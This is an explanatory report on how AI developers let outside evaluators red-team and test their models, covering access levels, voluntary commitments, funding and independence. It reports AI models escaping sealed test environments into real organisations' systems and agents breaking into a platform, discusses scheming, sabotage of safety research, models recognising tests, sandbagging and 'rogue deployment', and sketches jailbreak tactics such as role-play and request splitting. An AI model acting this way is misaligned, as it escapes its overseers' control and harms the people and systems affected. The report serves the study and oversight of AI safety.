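# Sharing red-team results and letting outside researchers test AI models after release

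## What developers share with outside researchers, and what they have promised

Developers, the companies that train and release AI models, test their models for dangerous abilities and faults. Many also let outsiders do some of the testing. An outside evaluator may be a research nonprofit, a security firm, a government institute or an individual contractor, such as a chemist. Because the developer does not employ them, these evaluators in principle have less reason to judge its models favorably. Developers then publish some of the evaluators' findings.

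Nearly all outside access depends on the developer's consent. The developer usually chooses the evaluator, decides how much access to give, and often has a say in what the evaluator publishes. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in autumn 2026 that no law yet required developers to bring in outside evaluators, though the European Union's AI Act recommends it.

### A chatbot and a dangerous chemical

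An evaluation is a structured test of a model. For example, a developer might want to know whether its chatbot could help someone make a chemical weapon. A tester would ask the chatbot a fixed set of questions about the chemistry and mark the answers against an expert's key. Other evaluations measure how a model tends to behave, such as whether it lies, or how well its protections work. A low mark on the chemistry questions could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the tester asked badly. Careful evaluators therefore work at elicitation, which means trying better prompts, adding tools or training the model further until they have some confidence that they are seeing its full ability.

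A model's safeguards include training that makes it refuse some requests, filters that block certain requests and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, and rules under which the developer closes accounts. If a chatbot refuses every question on a chemistry test, its score of zero shows that the refusals work, but not how much chemistry the model knows. To let evaluators measure that knowledge, a developer can give them access to a "helpful-only" model, which has extra training to answer any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside testers in biology and cybersecurity had tried its models both with and without safeguards. Testing both ways measures how much dangerous help a model could give without safeguards and how much of it still gets through with them.

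Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses. If a chatbot refuses a plain question about a dangerous chemical, for example, a red teamer might pose as a safety inspector, ask in another language, or split the request into ten questions that each look harmless. The developer can fix any weakness this exposes, but it learns less when every attempt fails, because the next attacker may think of something the red teamer did not. It therefore helps to have many red teamers with varied backgrounds. According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages, before launching GPT-4o in 2024. They had several months with successive checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in its training.

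People use "red teaming" inconsistently, which matters when a company promises to do it. OpenAI reserves the term for stress tests of particular safeguards and calls a gentler kind of testing "expert probing". For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, it asked specialists to work through their own biological scenarios with a helpful-only model and score how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. In their 2023 promises to the White House, companies used "red-teaming" far more loosely, to cover examining what a model can do as well as attacking its safeguards.

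When the chatbot goes on sale, the developer usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the tests and their results. The developer might include a sentence or two about the chemical, saying that the model gives no meaningful help and that outside experts looked into it. NPR noted that developers often leave out how the testers reached that result. Some developers go further and also write a risk report, in which they use the test results and other evidence to argue for a conclusion about how dangerous their models are.

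### Testing, reviewing and publishing

"External testing" in a press release can mean several different activities, and they support different conclusions.

Evaluators who test a model before release work on a checkpoint that the public has not seen. If the results are bad, the developer can still delay the launch or strengthen a filter. But the developer may also keep training the model or adjusting the filters after the evaluators finish, in which case customers get a slightly different chatbot from the one the evaluators tested.

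Post-release evaluation avoids that problem because the evaluator tests the product that people use. It also needs less cooperation from the developer, because anyone with an account can ask the chatbot about the chemical, even if the terms of use forbid it. The drawback is that any vulnerability the evaluator finds has been open to every other customer since launch.

An outsider who reviews a developer's own results may never use the chatbot. She reads the chemistry questions, the marking rules and a sample of the answers, and judges whether they support the developer's conclusion. OpenAI arranged this kind of review for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. The company had retrained it to be as dangerous as possible to test the worst case. Few groups outside the large developers have the equipment to repeat such an experiment. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to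 the reviewers' recommendations. A reviewer can catch flaws in the developer's reasoning, but she depends on the developer for the data.

Letting outsiders test a model and letting them publish the results are always separate decisions. An evaluator can test a chatbot thoroughly, find something alarming and have no right to tell anyone. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025, evaluators must get written approval before they publish, and the output of the company's unreleased models is confidential. Developers also sometimes publish at length about tests that no outsider has seen. A mention of outside experts in a system card is evidence that someone examined the model, but readers can't tell from it whether those experts would have described the work the same way.

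Developers can also share results with some people and not others. The public gets the system card and whatever reports evaluators are free to post. Selected researchers, who sign non-disclosure agreements, see more. OpenAI has given some of them unpublished test results and the model's reasoning traces, the text a model writes as it works towards an answer. Governments receive results too, though often at the developer's discretion. In February 2025 the US government's AI testing body authorised a company, Scale AI, to run evaluations on its behalf. Developers who used the service could choose whether to pass their results to government institutes, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

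Rival developers are a less obvious but sensible audience for red-team results. If splitting a request into ten questions gets past the safeguards on one company's chatbot, it may well work on others, and a public warning would reveal the method to attackers before anyone had fixed the problem. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and Meta and Amazon joined later, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. The Forum has since published technical guidance on safety and security.

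There is a decent argument for telling different people different amounts. Nobody outside a small group needs the exact prompts that got a weapon recipe out of a chatbot. But the same confidentiality can also hide results that are merely embarrassing, and a reader of the system card can't tell whether information was left out because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

### What accountability requires

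Companies often describe publishing test results as accountability. Scholars of public administration use the word more strictly. In a 2007 article, Mark Bovens proposed a definition that much of the field has adopted, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor answers to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

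In the chatbot example, the developer gives a kind of account when it writes in its system card that the model gives no useful help with the chemical. Outsiders can't judge that claim if they can't see the questions or try the model without its filters, and the developer has then offered transparency at best. If an outside evaluator is given access and concludes that the claim is false, she has judged it. But her finding has no consequence if the developer can release the chatbot anyway, keep the finding private and hire someone milder next time. A fine would be a consequence, and so would a board stopping the launch or customers leaving, though customers would first have to find out.

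Most of what AI developers owe to outsiders comes from voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires them to make or keep. The value of those promises depends a good deal on their wording.

### The promises, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden White House, four of which concern outsiders. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies commit to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", with help from "independent domain experts". They also promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They promised to offer bounties or prizes to people who responsibly disclose weaknesses, reasoning that some weaknesses survive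 even robust red teaming. Finally, they promised to publish "reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", including the results of adversarial tests.

Under the commitments, companies need to report on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and the text names nobody but the company to decide that. The phrase "within scope" limits the commitments further. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a chatbot that only equalled GPT-4, then the best on the market, was not covered. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the standard for comparison in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) became each company's own most advanced model. That brought in developers who were behind the leaders, but cheaper and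 weaker models for the mass market were still not covered.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later scored the signatories on their public record in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They point out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did, and that only the commitment on public reporting obliged a company to disclose anything about its own compliance. In Bovens's terms, the companies agreed to give a partial account, but not to any particular forum.

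At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed further commitments with the British and South Korean governments. They included Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risk down, which is a stronger promise than any in the White House text.

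The Seoul wording is weaker on outsiders. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived by AGORA, states that risk assessments should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Companies will be open with the public except where openness would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should share what they hold back with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, again as appropriate. They will also explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks, a promise a company could keep by announcing that none do. The section on accountability commits companies to maintain internal governance frameworks and assign staff and resources to them, but not to answer to anyone outside the company.

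In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". This is the clearest promise of post-release access in any of these texts, and it gives a named body the means to question developers' claims. NIST said the institute would also give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. NIST did not claim any power to hold back a release, and the announcement does not commit anyone to publishing results.

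The institute has since changed its name twice. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with it in May 2026. NIST described these in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* as covering "pre-deployment evaluations and other research". Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 deals and that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. In June President Trump signed an order for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, though Newsday reported that developers could decline.

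How the government tests models is harder for the public to follow. The White House finalised its framework for the voluntary tests in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, PBS News reported in *AP sources* (2026) that officials at the centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A body that takes direction from politicians may still test models competently, but outsiders have less reason to trust it when it says nothing about a model than when it criticises one.

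The latest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a one-page document formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they do what people intend) during training and deployment, and to empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works. Each also promises to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

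For the first time, the companies promised as a group that an outsider would examine their controls and that a named body would be told the result, which improves on the earlier "as appropriate". But in 2026 they promised to have outsiders check that their controls work as the companies intend, whereas in 2023 they had promised to have outsiders attack their models. An auditor could confirm that a chatbot's filter catches every request it was built to catch without testing whether a chemist could get around it. The companies remain free to do more. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing, and the quoted text contains no promise to publish what the auditors find.

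The Accord is not a law, and its signatories say only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, could still punish a company for breaking a public promise. The commission would first have to learn of the breach, and under the Accord the auditor sends its report to the company's own board.

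## Choosing the evaluator, the question and the funding

Under voluntary arrangements, the developer makes most of the decisions about which outside evaluator will test its model, what the evaluator will try to find out and who will pay for the work. Even if the developer makes these decisions in good faith, it can get a more favorable result than a different evaluator, working on a different question, would have given.

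### Who does the testing

Most specialist evaluators are small nonprofits, according to CNBC (2026). The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It measures how much these agents can do and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, where a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. SecureBio works on biological risks, and its test of virology knowledge was part of the outside testing of GPT-5. Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave.

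People who work for or fund these groups tend to be worried about AI already, so they have little reason to flatter a developer. The same worry might lead them to read an ambiguous result as alarming, and readers should allow for that too. None of the groups has the legal power to demand access.

Commercial firms include Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture; Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it works. Firms can raise money from investors and grow quickly, and they may know more than research groups about how businesses use AI. But a firm needs its next contract, and it has the same standing as any other contractor, as in OpenAI's contract excerpts, which call the evaluator "Supplier".

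A firm may also help run tests that later have to be investigated. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and into the systems of real organisations. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, the signatories asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, and complained that Anthropic had not answered when first asked.

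Government institutes have knowledge that nobody else can easily buy. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the American centre and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. Institute staff do not depend on developers for their salaries, but they do answer to politicians, who may want their country's AI companies to succeed.

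Both institutes still need the developer's consent. But Founders Pledge (2026), a charity that advises donors, describes the European Union's AI Office as the first regulator with binding enforcement powers over the most advanced AI, from 2 August 2026.

Developers also hire individual experts, such as the chemist in the earlier example. She knows which steps of a synthesis beginners fail at, and a general AI researcher may not. She probably knows much less about elicitation, so she may conclude that a model lacks knowledge when she has only prompted it badly. If the developer's summary understates her findings, she has to object without an institution behind her, and she has probably signed a non-disclosure agreement.

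### Three forms of outside assessment

In November 2025 OpenAI sorted its outside assessments into independent evaluation, methodology review and expert probing. Each can support a different claim.

In an independent evaluation, the outside team uses its own methods. For GPT-5, such teams tested long autonomous tasks, scheming, planning laboratory work and hacking, among other things. This kind of evaluation supports a claim about the model itself. If the developer's questions and an outsider's different test both suggest that a chatbot is bad at making the dangerous chemical, the conclusion no longer rests on one set of questions. It still depends on how hard the outsider tried to bring out the ability. Evaluators are also hard to compare because, as the Frontier Model Forum noted in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the field has no technical standards for these tests.

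A methodology review supports a claim about the developer's tests and reasoning. The reviewer might point out, for example, that the chemistry questions cover textbook knowledge but skip the practical steps where most attempts fail. She would be less likely to find a bug in the marking software because, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, reviewers cannot catch errors that appear only when the tests run. The outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment was a methodology review.

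Expert probing supports claims about how useful a model seems to someone who knows the work. The biology experts who judged how much OpenAI's models would help a novice could fill gaps in the instructions without noticing, so their scores are informed guesses about what a beginner would manage. A trial with real beginners would be better evidence, but it would take longer and cost more.

OpenAI's list leaves out replication, in which an outsider runs the developer's own tests again. This is the kind of check most likely to expose a bug. According to the Frontier Model Forum, replication has revealed errors in how developers ran their tests and has shown that some models gave different answers after small changes in wording. Replication requires a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original test, which are often hard to get. Assessors therefore tend to recheck only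 the most important results, such as a score just below the level at which the developer would have to add safeguards.

The Forum also describes "supplementation", in which outsiders add expertise or labor to the developer's own testing. For example, a developer might hire a chemist to help write the questions. The Forum acknowledges that supplementation has less to do with evaluating safety claims.

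### A narrow question and a broad one

In September 2026 METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model. The assessment focused on whether the model could speed up AI research and development, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR said its summary did not assess the model's alignment.

A reader might well have wanted an answer to the broader question of whether Anthropic could lose control of this model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides that question into parts. It recommends that an assessor study the developer's internal incidents and ask whether training might be hiding evidence of something worse. The assessor should also work out whether agents inside the company could do serious harm without being caught, and estimate how much automation is speeding up the development of more capable models.

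The Opus 5.5 work addressed only the part about speed. If METR had found that the model would hardly accelerate research, that would have been reassuring about the pace of development, but it would have been very little evidence about whether the model might deceive its users or sabotage its developer's work. The statement "METR evaluated Opus 5.5" would still be true, and many readers would take it to mean that METR had found the model safe.

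Narrow questions are still worth asking, because evaluators can answer them. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They placed each model in a simulated AI company as a research assistant. They also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use, because a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. A good result would be useful to a company that wants to give its safety research to a model, but it would not show whether the same model would help a stranger make a poison.

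METR's first Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026, is at the broad end. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the team had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Nobody could have reached that conclusion by testing a chatbot from outside, because it depends partly on how well each company monitors its own agents. But broad questions require more judgement, and there is a lot of room to disagree about what is "plausible".

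A developer that sets the question can influence an evaluation's findings even if everyone is honest. It might ask a chemist whether a chatbot gives correct instructions for a synthesis, when the greater danger is that the chatbot helps people buy the ingredients unnoticed. The chemist's report could be accurate but miss that danger.

The timing of tests also matters. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Some evaluators want to test models during training because a company's own agents may do damage long before customers use them.

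### Who pays

In the simplest arrangement, the developer pays the evaluator a fee. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credit for using its models, and some decline. The company says payment never depends on the result. Excerpts from its contracts show that the terms of the agreement are confidential, which presumably stops evaluators from disclosing what they earned.

In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research argues that evaluation should follow the model of larger, established industries and that evaluators should generally receive a fair market price. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation, and rejects work that would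 misrepresent its research.

METR, by contrast, accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. CNBC reported that this included its investigation of OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. But METR does use large amounts of free model access from developers. This is a kind of payment, because an evaluator who runs thousands of tests would otherwise face a large bill, and developers can withdraw the access. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, listed free access among the reasons METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

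Donations cover most of METR's costs. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single philanthropic initiative. In August 2026, METR said it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. CNBC compared this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. Barnes had previously been open to gifts from AI company employees, within limits, but METR now refuses any gift from employees of the leading developers.

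Critics still question METR's independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, objected to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, alleged in more detail that Anthropic shares owned by Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, help fund two philanthropic bodies, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that these support METR.

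Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz has said that all his Anthropic shares are in his foundation. Neither of the two bodies appears on METR's public donor list, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds whose original donors aren't visible. Even if Bass were right, the link would be looser than a fee from Anthropic, because Anthropic would not be deciding whether METR got paid. But a donor with a large stake in a company has a reason to hope that the company's evaluator finds nothing terrible.

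Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so the institutes don't depend on money from developers or donors, though a new government can cut their budgets. Some public money also goes to private evaluators. METR receives funding from the UK institute and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

### Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company. Faculty will lead the work, which includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly. It said it was doing so because the work is important and urgent, and that in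 the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

Anthropic and Accenture already did a lot of business together. In December 2025 they had announced a joint business group to sell services built around Claude. About 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, and tens of thousands of its developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The companies also planned a jointly funded centre for designing new services and a joint product to help large firms adopt Claude Code.

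Accenture makes money by persuading its clients to adopt Claude, and its subsidiary Faculty now tests whether Claude is safe. This is a bigger problem than the evaluation fee, because a damning report from Faculty could cost Accenture sales even if Anthropic took the criticism well and paid in full. In an open letter published on the day of the announcement, AI researchers opposed this kind of overlap.

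Nothing public suggests that Faculty has softened a finding, and Anthropic disclosed the funding. But an arrangement like this makes a favourable report less persuasive, because readers cannot tell whether the commercial relationship affected it.

### Can a paid evaluator be independent?

There are only a few leading developers, so an evaluator that loses one of them as a customer loses a large share of its market. Everyone involved knows this, so the developer does not need to threaten anybody. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" Rules against paying for a particular result do not ease this worry much, because they protect the current fee and the evaluator is worried about the next contract.

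Letting developers choose the evaluator creates a separate problem, even if no one is paid. Honest teams may use different methods, some of which tend to find more danger than others. If developers keep inviting the teams that find less, the published results will make the models look safer than they are, even though every team reported what it saw. METR's refusal of money doesn't prevent this, because a developer can invite someone else. METR lists 15 model evaluations and marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developers. The other three, which it did without company involvement, were all of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models.

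Defenders of developer funding reply that few organisations can do the work and that someone has to pay them. They are right about the shortage. CNBC found that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the companies it studies employ thousands. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes is struggling to hire enough researchers despite the new money. AI companies compete for the same people and can offer them far more.

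Realistic tests are expensive too. One evaluator told Axios that his team would have to buy information about serious, unpublished software flaws to test whether a model could exploit them. Hackers and governments trade this information on a market where a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against Russia and North Korea. When he raised this with a leading AI company, it suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead. An evaluator without a rich backer may have to settle for an easier test, which gives less evidence of what the model could do to a real target.

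This reply is a good defence of letting developers pay for evaluations but a weak one of letting them choose the evaluator, because a company can put money into a fund and leave someone else to pick. The shortage of evaluators may also be protecting them for now, because a developer that falls out with METR can't easily replace it. As more firms enter the market, developers will find it easier to shop around. Vals AI, a start-up that builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round, according to CNBC.

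### The comparison with financial audit

Financial auditing shows that an examination can still have value when the client pays for it. American companies listed on a stock exchange pay the firms that audit their accounts, and investors rely on the results. But the law restricts this arrangement, and Congress wrote many of the restrictions after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more in 2000 from consulting and other services for Enron than from auditing it.

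Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of independent directors, not the managers whose figures are in question, hires the auditor and sets its pay. The law bars the auditor from many other kinds of work for the same client. The partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years. A public board inspects the audit firms and can punish them.

Almost none of this exists for AI. A developer's managers can pick the evaluator, and no inspector checks the evaluator's work. American rules also bar an audit firm from a direct business relationship with a company it audits, except for ordinary dealings such as buying its products. A joint business group like the one Accenture has with Anthropic would very probably disqualify an auditor.

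Financial auditors also follow detailed accounting standards, so another accountant can review a lenient audit and show where it went wrong. Without agreed standards for testing AI models, it is much harder to tell a lenient evaluation from an honest difference in method. A listed company must also file audited accounts, so an auditor who refuses to sign causes it serious trouble, whereas an AI developer can still sell a model that an evaluator refuses to endorse.

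Even with all these protections, audits fail. EY audited Wirecard, a German payments company, for years before Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. Rules about how examiners are chosen and paid make a corrupt or lazy examination less likely, but they can't ensure that the examiner is competent.

Some American lawmakers want to adopt part of the audit model. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposes that the government license "independent verification organisations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's head, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Two members of Congress included the idea in a bill in July 2026, and California's governor has since signed two related state bills, one of which creates a registry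 of AI auditors.

Licensing gives evaluators a reason not to go easy on clients, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed evaluator. A licensing scheme would therefore work better if someone else made the choice. The pooled funding that Anthropic says it would prefer could help. Auditing offers a precedent. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a compulsory levy on listed companies funded the inspectors of their auditors, and the companies could not choose those inspectors.

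## Deciding how much access to give

After choosing an evaluator and agreeing on a question, the developer decides what the evaluator may use. This limits what the evaluator can conclude.

### What a developer can offer

The most restricted option is to give researchers the public product with all its safeguards running. This is the right way to test what a customer can get today, but a poor way to measure a model's ability. The safeguards interfere with the measurement, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on the number of messages may leave an evaluator with too few answers for reliable statistics.

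An evaluator can measure how much the filters were blocking by testing the model with them off. The model may still refuse to help, because refusal training changes the model itself. To measure the model's knowledge, the evaluator also needs the helpful-only version, which hasn't been trained to refuse.

An evaluator who can read all of a model's reasoning traces can often tell whether a poor answer came from a lack of knowledge or a refusal to help, and whether the model recognised that it was being tested. But the traces may not include everything that affected the answer.

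Checkpoints from different stages of training let her find out when the chatbot learned the chemistry, and whether later training removed a harmful behavior or only made it harder to detect. The last checkpoint before launch matters most to customers because it is closest to what they will use.

Some evaluators also want to look inside the model. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in ten thousand attempts. An evaluator could ask thousands of times and never see it. If the developer shows her the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, she can estimate how often the answer would appear from far fewer attempts. If she can train the model further on her own data, she can find out what somebody else could turn it into. This matters most when customers can retrain the model. If she has the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and can watch the model's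 internal activity as it runs, she can look for signs that it is deliberately doing badly on a test. Researchers have done this with models that anyone can download, but according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed commercial model as of January 2026.

Evaluators can learn things from a developer's documents that they can't learn by prompting the model. A list of topics excluded from the training data shows whether the developer tried to keep out weapons chemistry. Internal test reports show whether the developer's staff found something that the evaluator missed. A developer that won't share the reports can instead give an attestation, a formal statement on a particular point. OpenAI gave METR one, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR would have learned more by reading those results, but an attestation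 at least commits the company to a specific claim.

Access to the developer's staff helps with more mundane problems. If the chatbot suddenly refuses everything, an engineer may be able to tell the evaluator in a minute that somebody left a filter on.

Access to documents and other resources is less useful when evaluators have little time. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only the obvious weaknesses, because they can't design new tests or rerun the ones that failed. But a longer test before launch gives the developer more time to change the model before customers get it. One way to avoid this problem is to test continuously instead of scheduling tests around launches. In May 2025 AISI, the British institute, began a continuing project to attack OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The project covered both ChatGPT Agent and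 GPT-5.

### One filter, tested twice

Suppose a developer says a filter stops its chatbot from helping people make a dangerous chemical. An evaluator writes 100 questions about making the chemical, puts them to the public version, and gets four useful answers.

She has shown that a customer who asks these questions in these words usually won't get a useful answer. She doesn't know whether the filter blocked the other 96, the model refused by itself, or the model answered but got the chemistry wrong. She also doesn't know what would happen if a customer reworded the questions.

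She then puts the same questions to the same version of the model with the filters off, and gets 60 useful answers. The filter seems to work on these questions, as the developer said. But she has also learned that the model contains a good deal of information about the chemical and that its refusal training often fails, so anyone who gets past the filter will get real help. The first result alone would have made the chatbot look much less dangerous than it is.

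Suppose instead that she had got only five useful answers with the filters off. The filters would then have had almost nothing to block, so their good score in the first test would be no evidence that they work. The model might lack the knowledge or might be refusing, and she would need to test a helpful-only version to find out which. If that version also gave only five useful answers after she had tried hard to get more, the most likely explanation would be that the model lacks the knowledge.

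Neither run shows how hard the filter is to beat. She needs red teamers to attack it to find that out, and they will work faster if they can see how the filter scored each message. She should also ask some harmless chemistry questions, because a filter that blocks all chemistry would do very well on her 100 questions but be useless to a student.

### Three levels of access

"Limited access" can mean many different things, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each of which combines access to the model with information and time.

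Access Level 1 (AL1) is "black-box" access, in which the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. It includes checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the model's full reasoning and the ability to switch filters off. The developer also provides basic information, such as which topics it excluded from training and what safeguards it uses, and allows at least 20 business days. The authors think this level might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.

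AL2 is "grey-box" access. The evaluator can also retrain the model on her own data and see the probabilities it assigns to words and how the filters respond to each message. The developer describes its own tests in detail. This level is meant for models much more capable than the last.

At AL3, or "white-box" access, an outside researcher can examine and alter the model's internal workings, test the filters separately from the model, and read full internal reports and transcripts. She gets more than 20 business days. The paper suggests AL3 when a release decision depends on the result, or when a model is far more capable than its predecessors.

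The access levels were designed partly to interpret the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code describes three standards for what is appropriate, and each level is meant to match one. AL1 corresponds to "best practice", meaning what developers already generally accept. AL2 corresponds to "the state of the art", because some developers have at times provided parts of it. AL3 corresponds to "more innovative" methods.

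This is the authors' interpretation, and they acknowledge that the Code leaves room for others. They also warn that meeting one of these standards may not be enough to comply. "Best practice" is also circular if it means what developers already do, because developers that all give outsiders very little access would then have set themselves a low standard. The Code's firmer details help with this, especially the 20 business days, which it treats as enough time for most evaluations.

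The levels can also hide differences between kinds of access. A developer might share comprehensive documents but allow only black-box testing, and the authors think one kind of access often can't replace another. An evaluator could read everything about how a developer trained a model and still miss a hidden flaw that she would have found by looking inside the model. Readers would learn more from "AL2" in a system card than from "external testing", but they would still need details of the access.

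### What developers say they granted

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about risks from AI, has asked developers how much access they gave outside evaluators before release. The table shows the answers the institute published in late 2025. The entry for Anthropic comes from the company's public documents.

| Developer and model | Longest continuous access | Deepest access to the model |
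|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | More than two weeks, up to three | Helpful-only version, no filters |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than three weeks, up to five | Filters off |
| xAI, Grok-4 | More than five weeks | Helpful-only version, no filters |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Helpful-only version, no filters |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | Early version of the model |

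The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's outside evaluators had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for about a week.

The Code's figure of twenty business days is four weeks. OpenAI's longest test of GPT-5 was shorter than that, and Anthropic's was much shorter. Google DeepMind's answer could mean more or less than four weeks. Only xAI reported a clearly longer test, which is surprising because it said in an earlier round of the Future of Life Institute's survey that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. It may have changed its policy. But xAI didn't name its evaluators, so nobody can ask them about their work, whereas OpenAI named nine groups and said what each had tested. Two weeks of work by METR, which published its own report on GPT-5, is better evidence than five weeks of work by unnamed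 evaluators.

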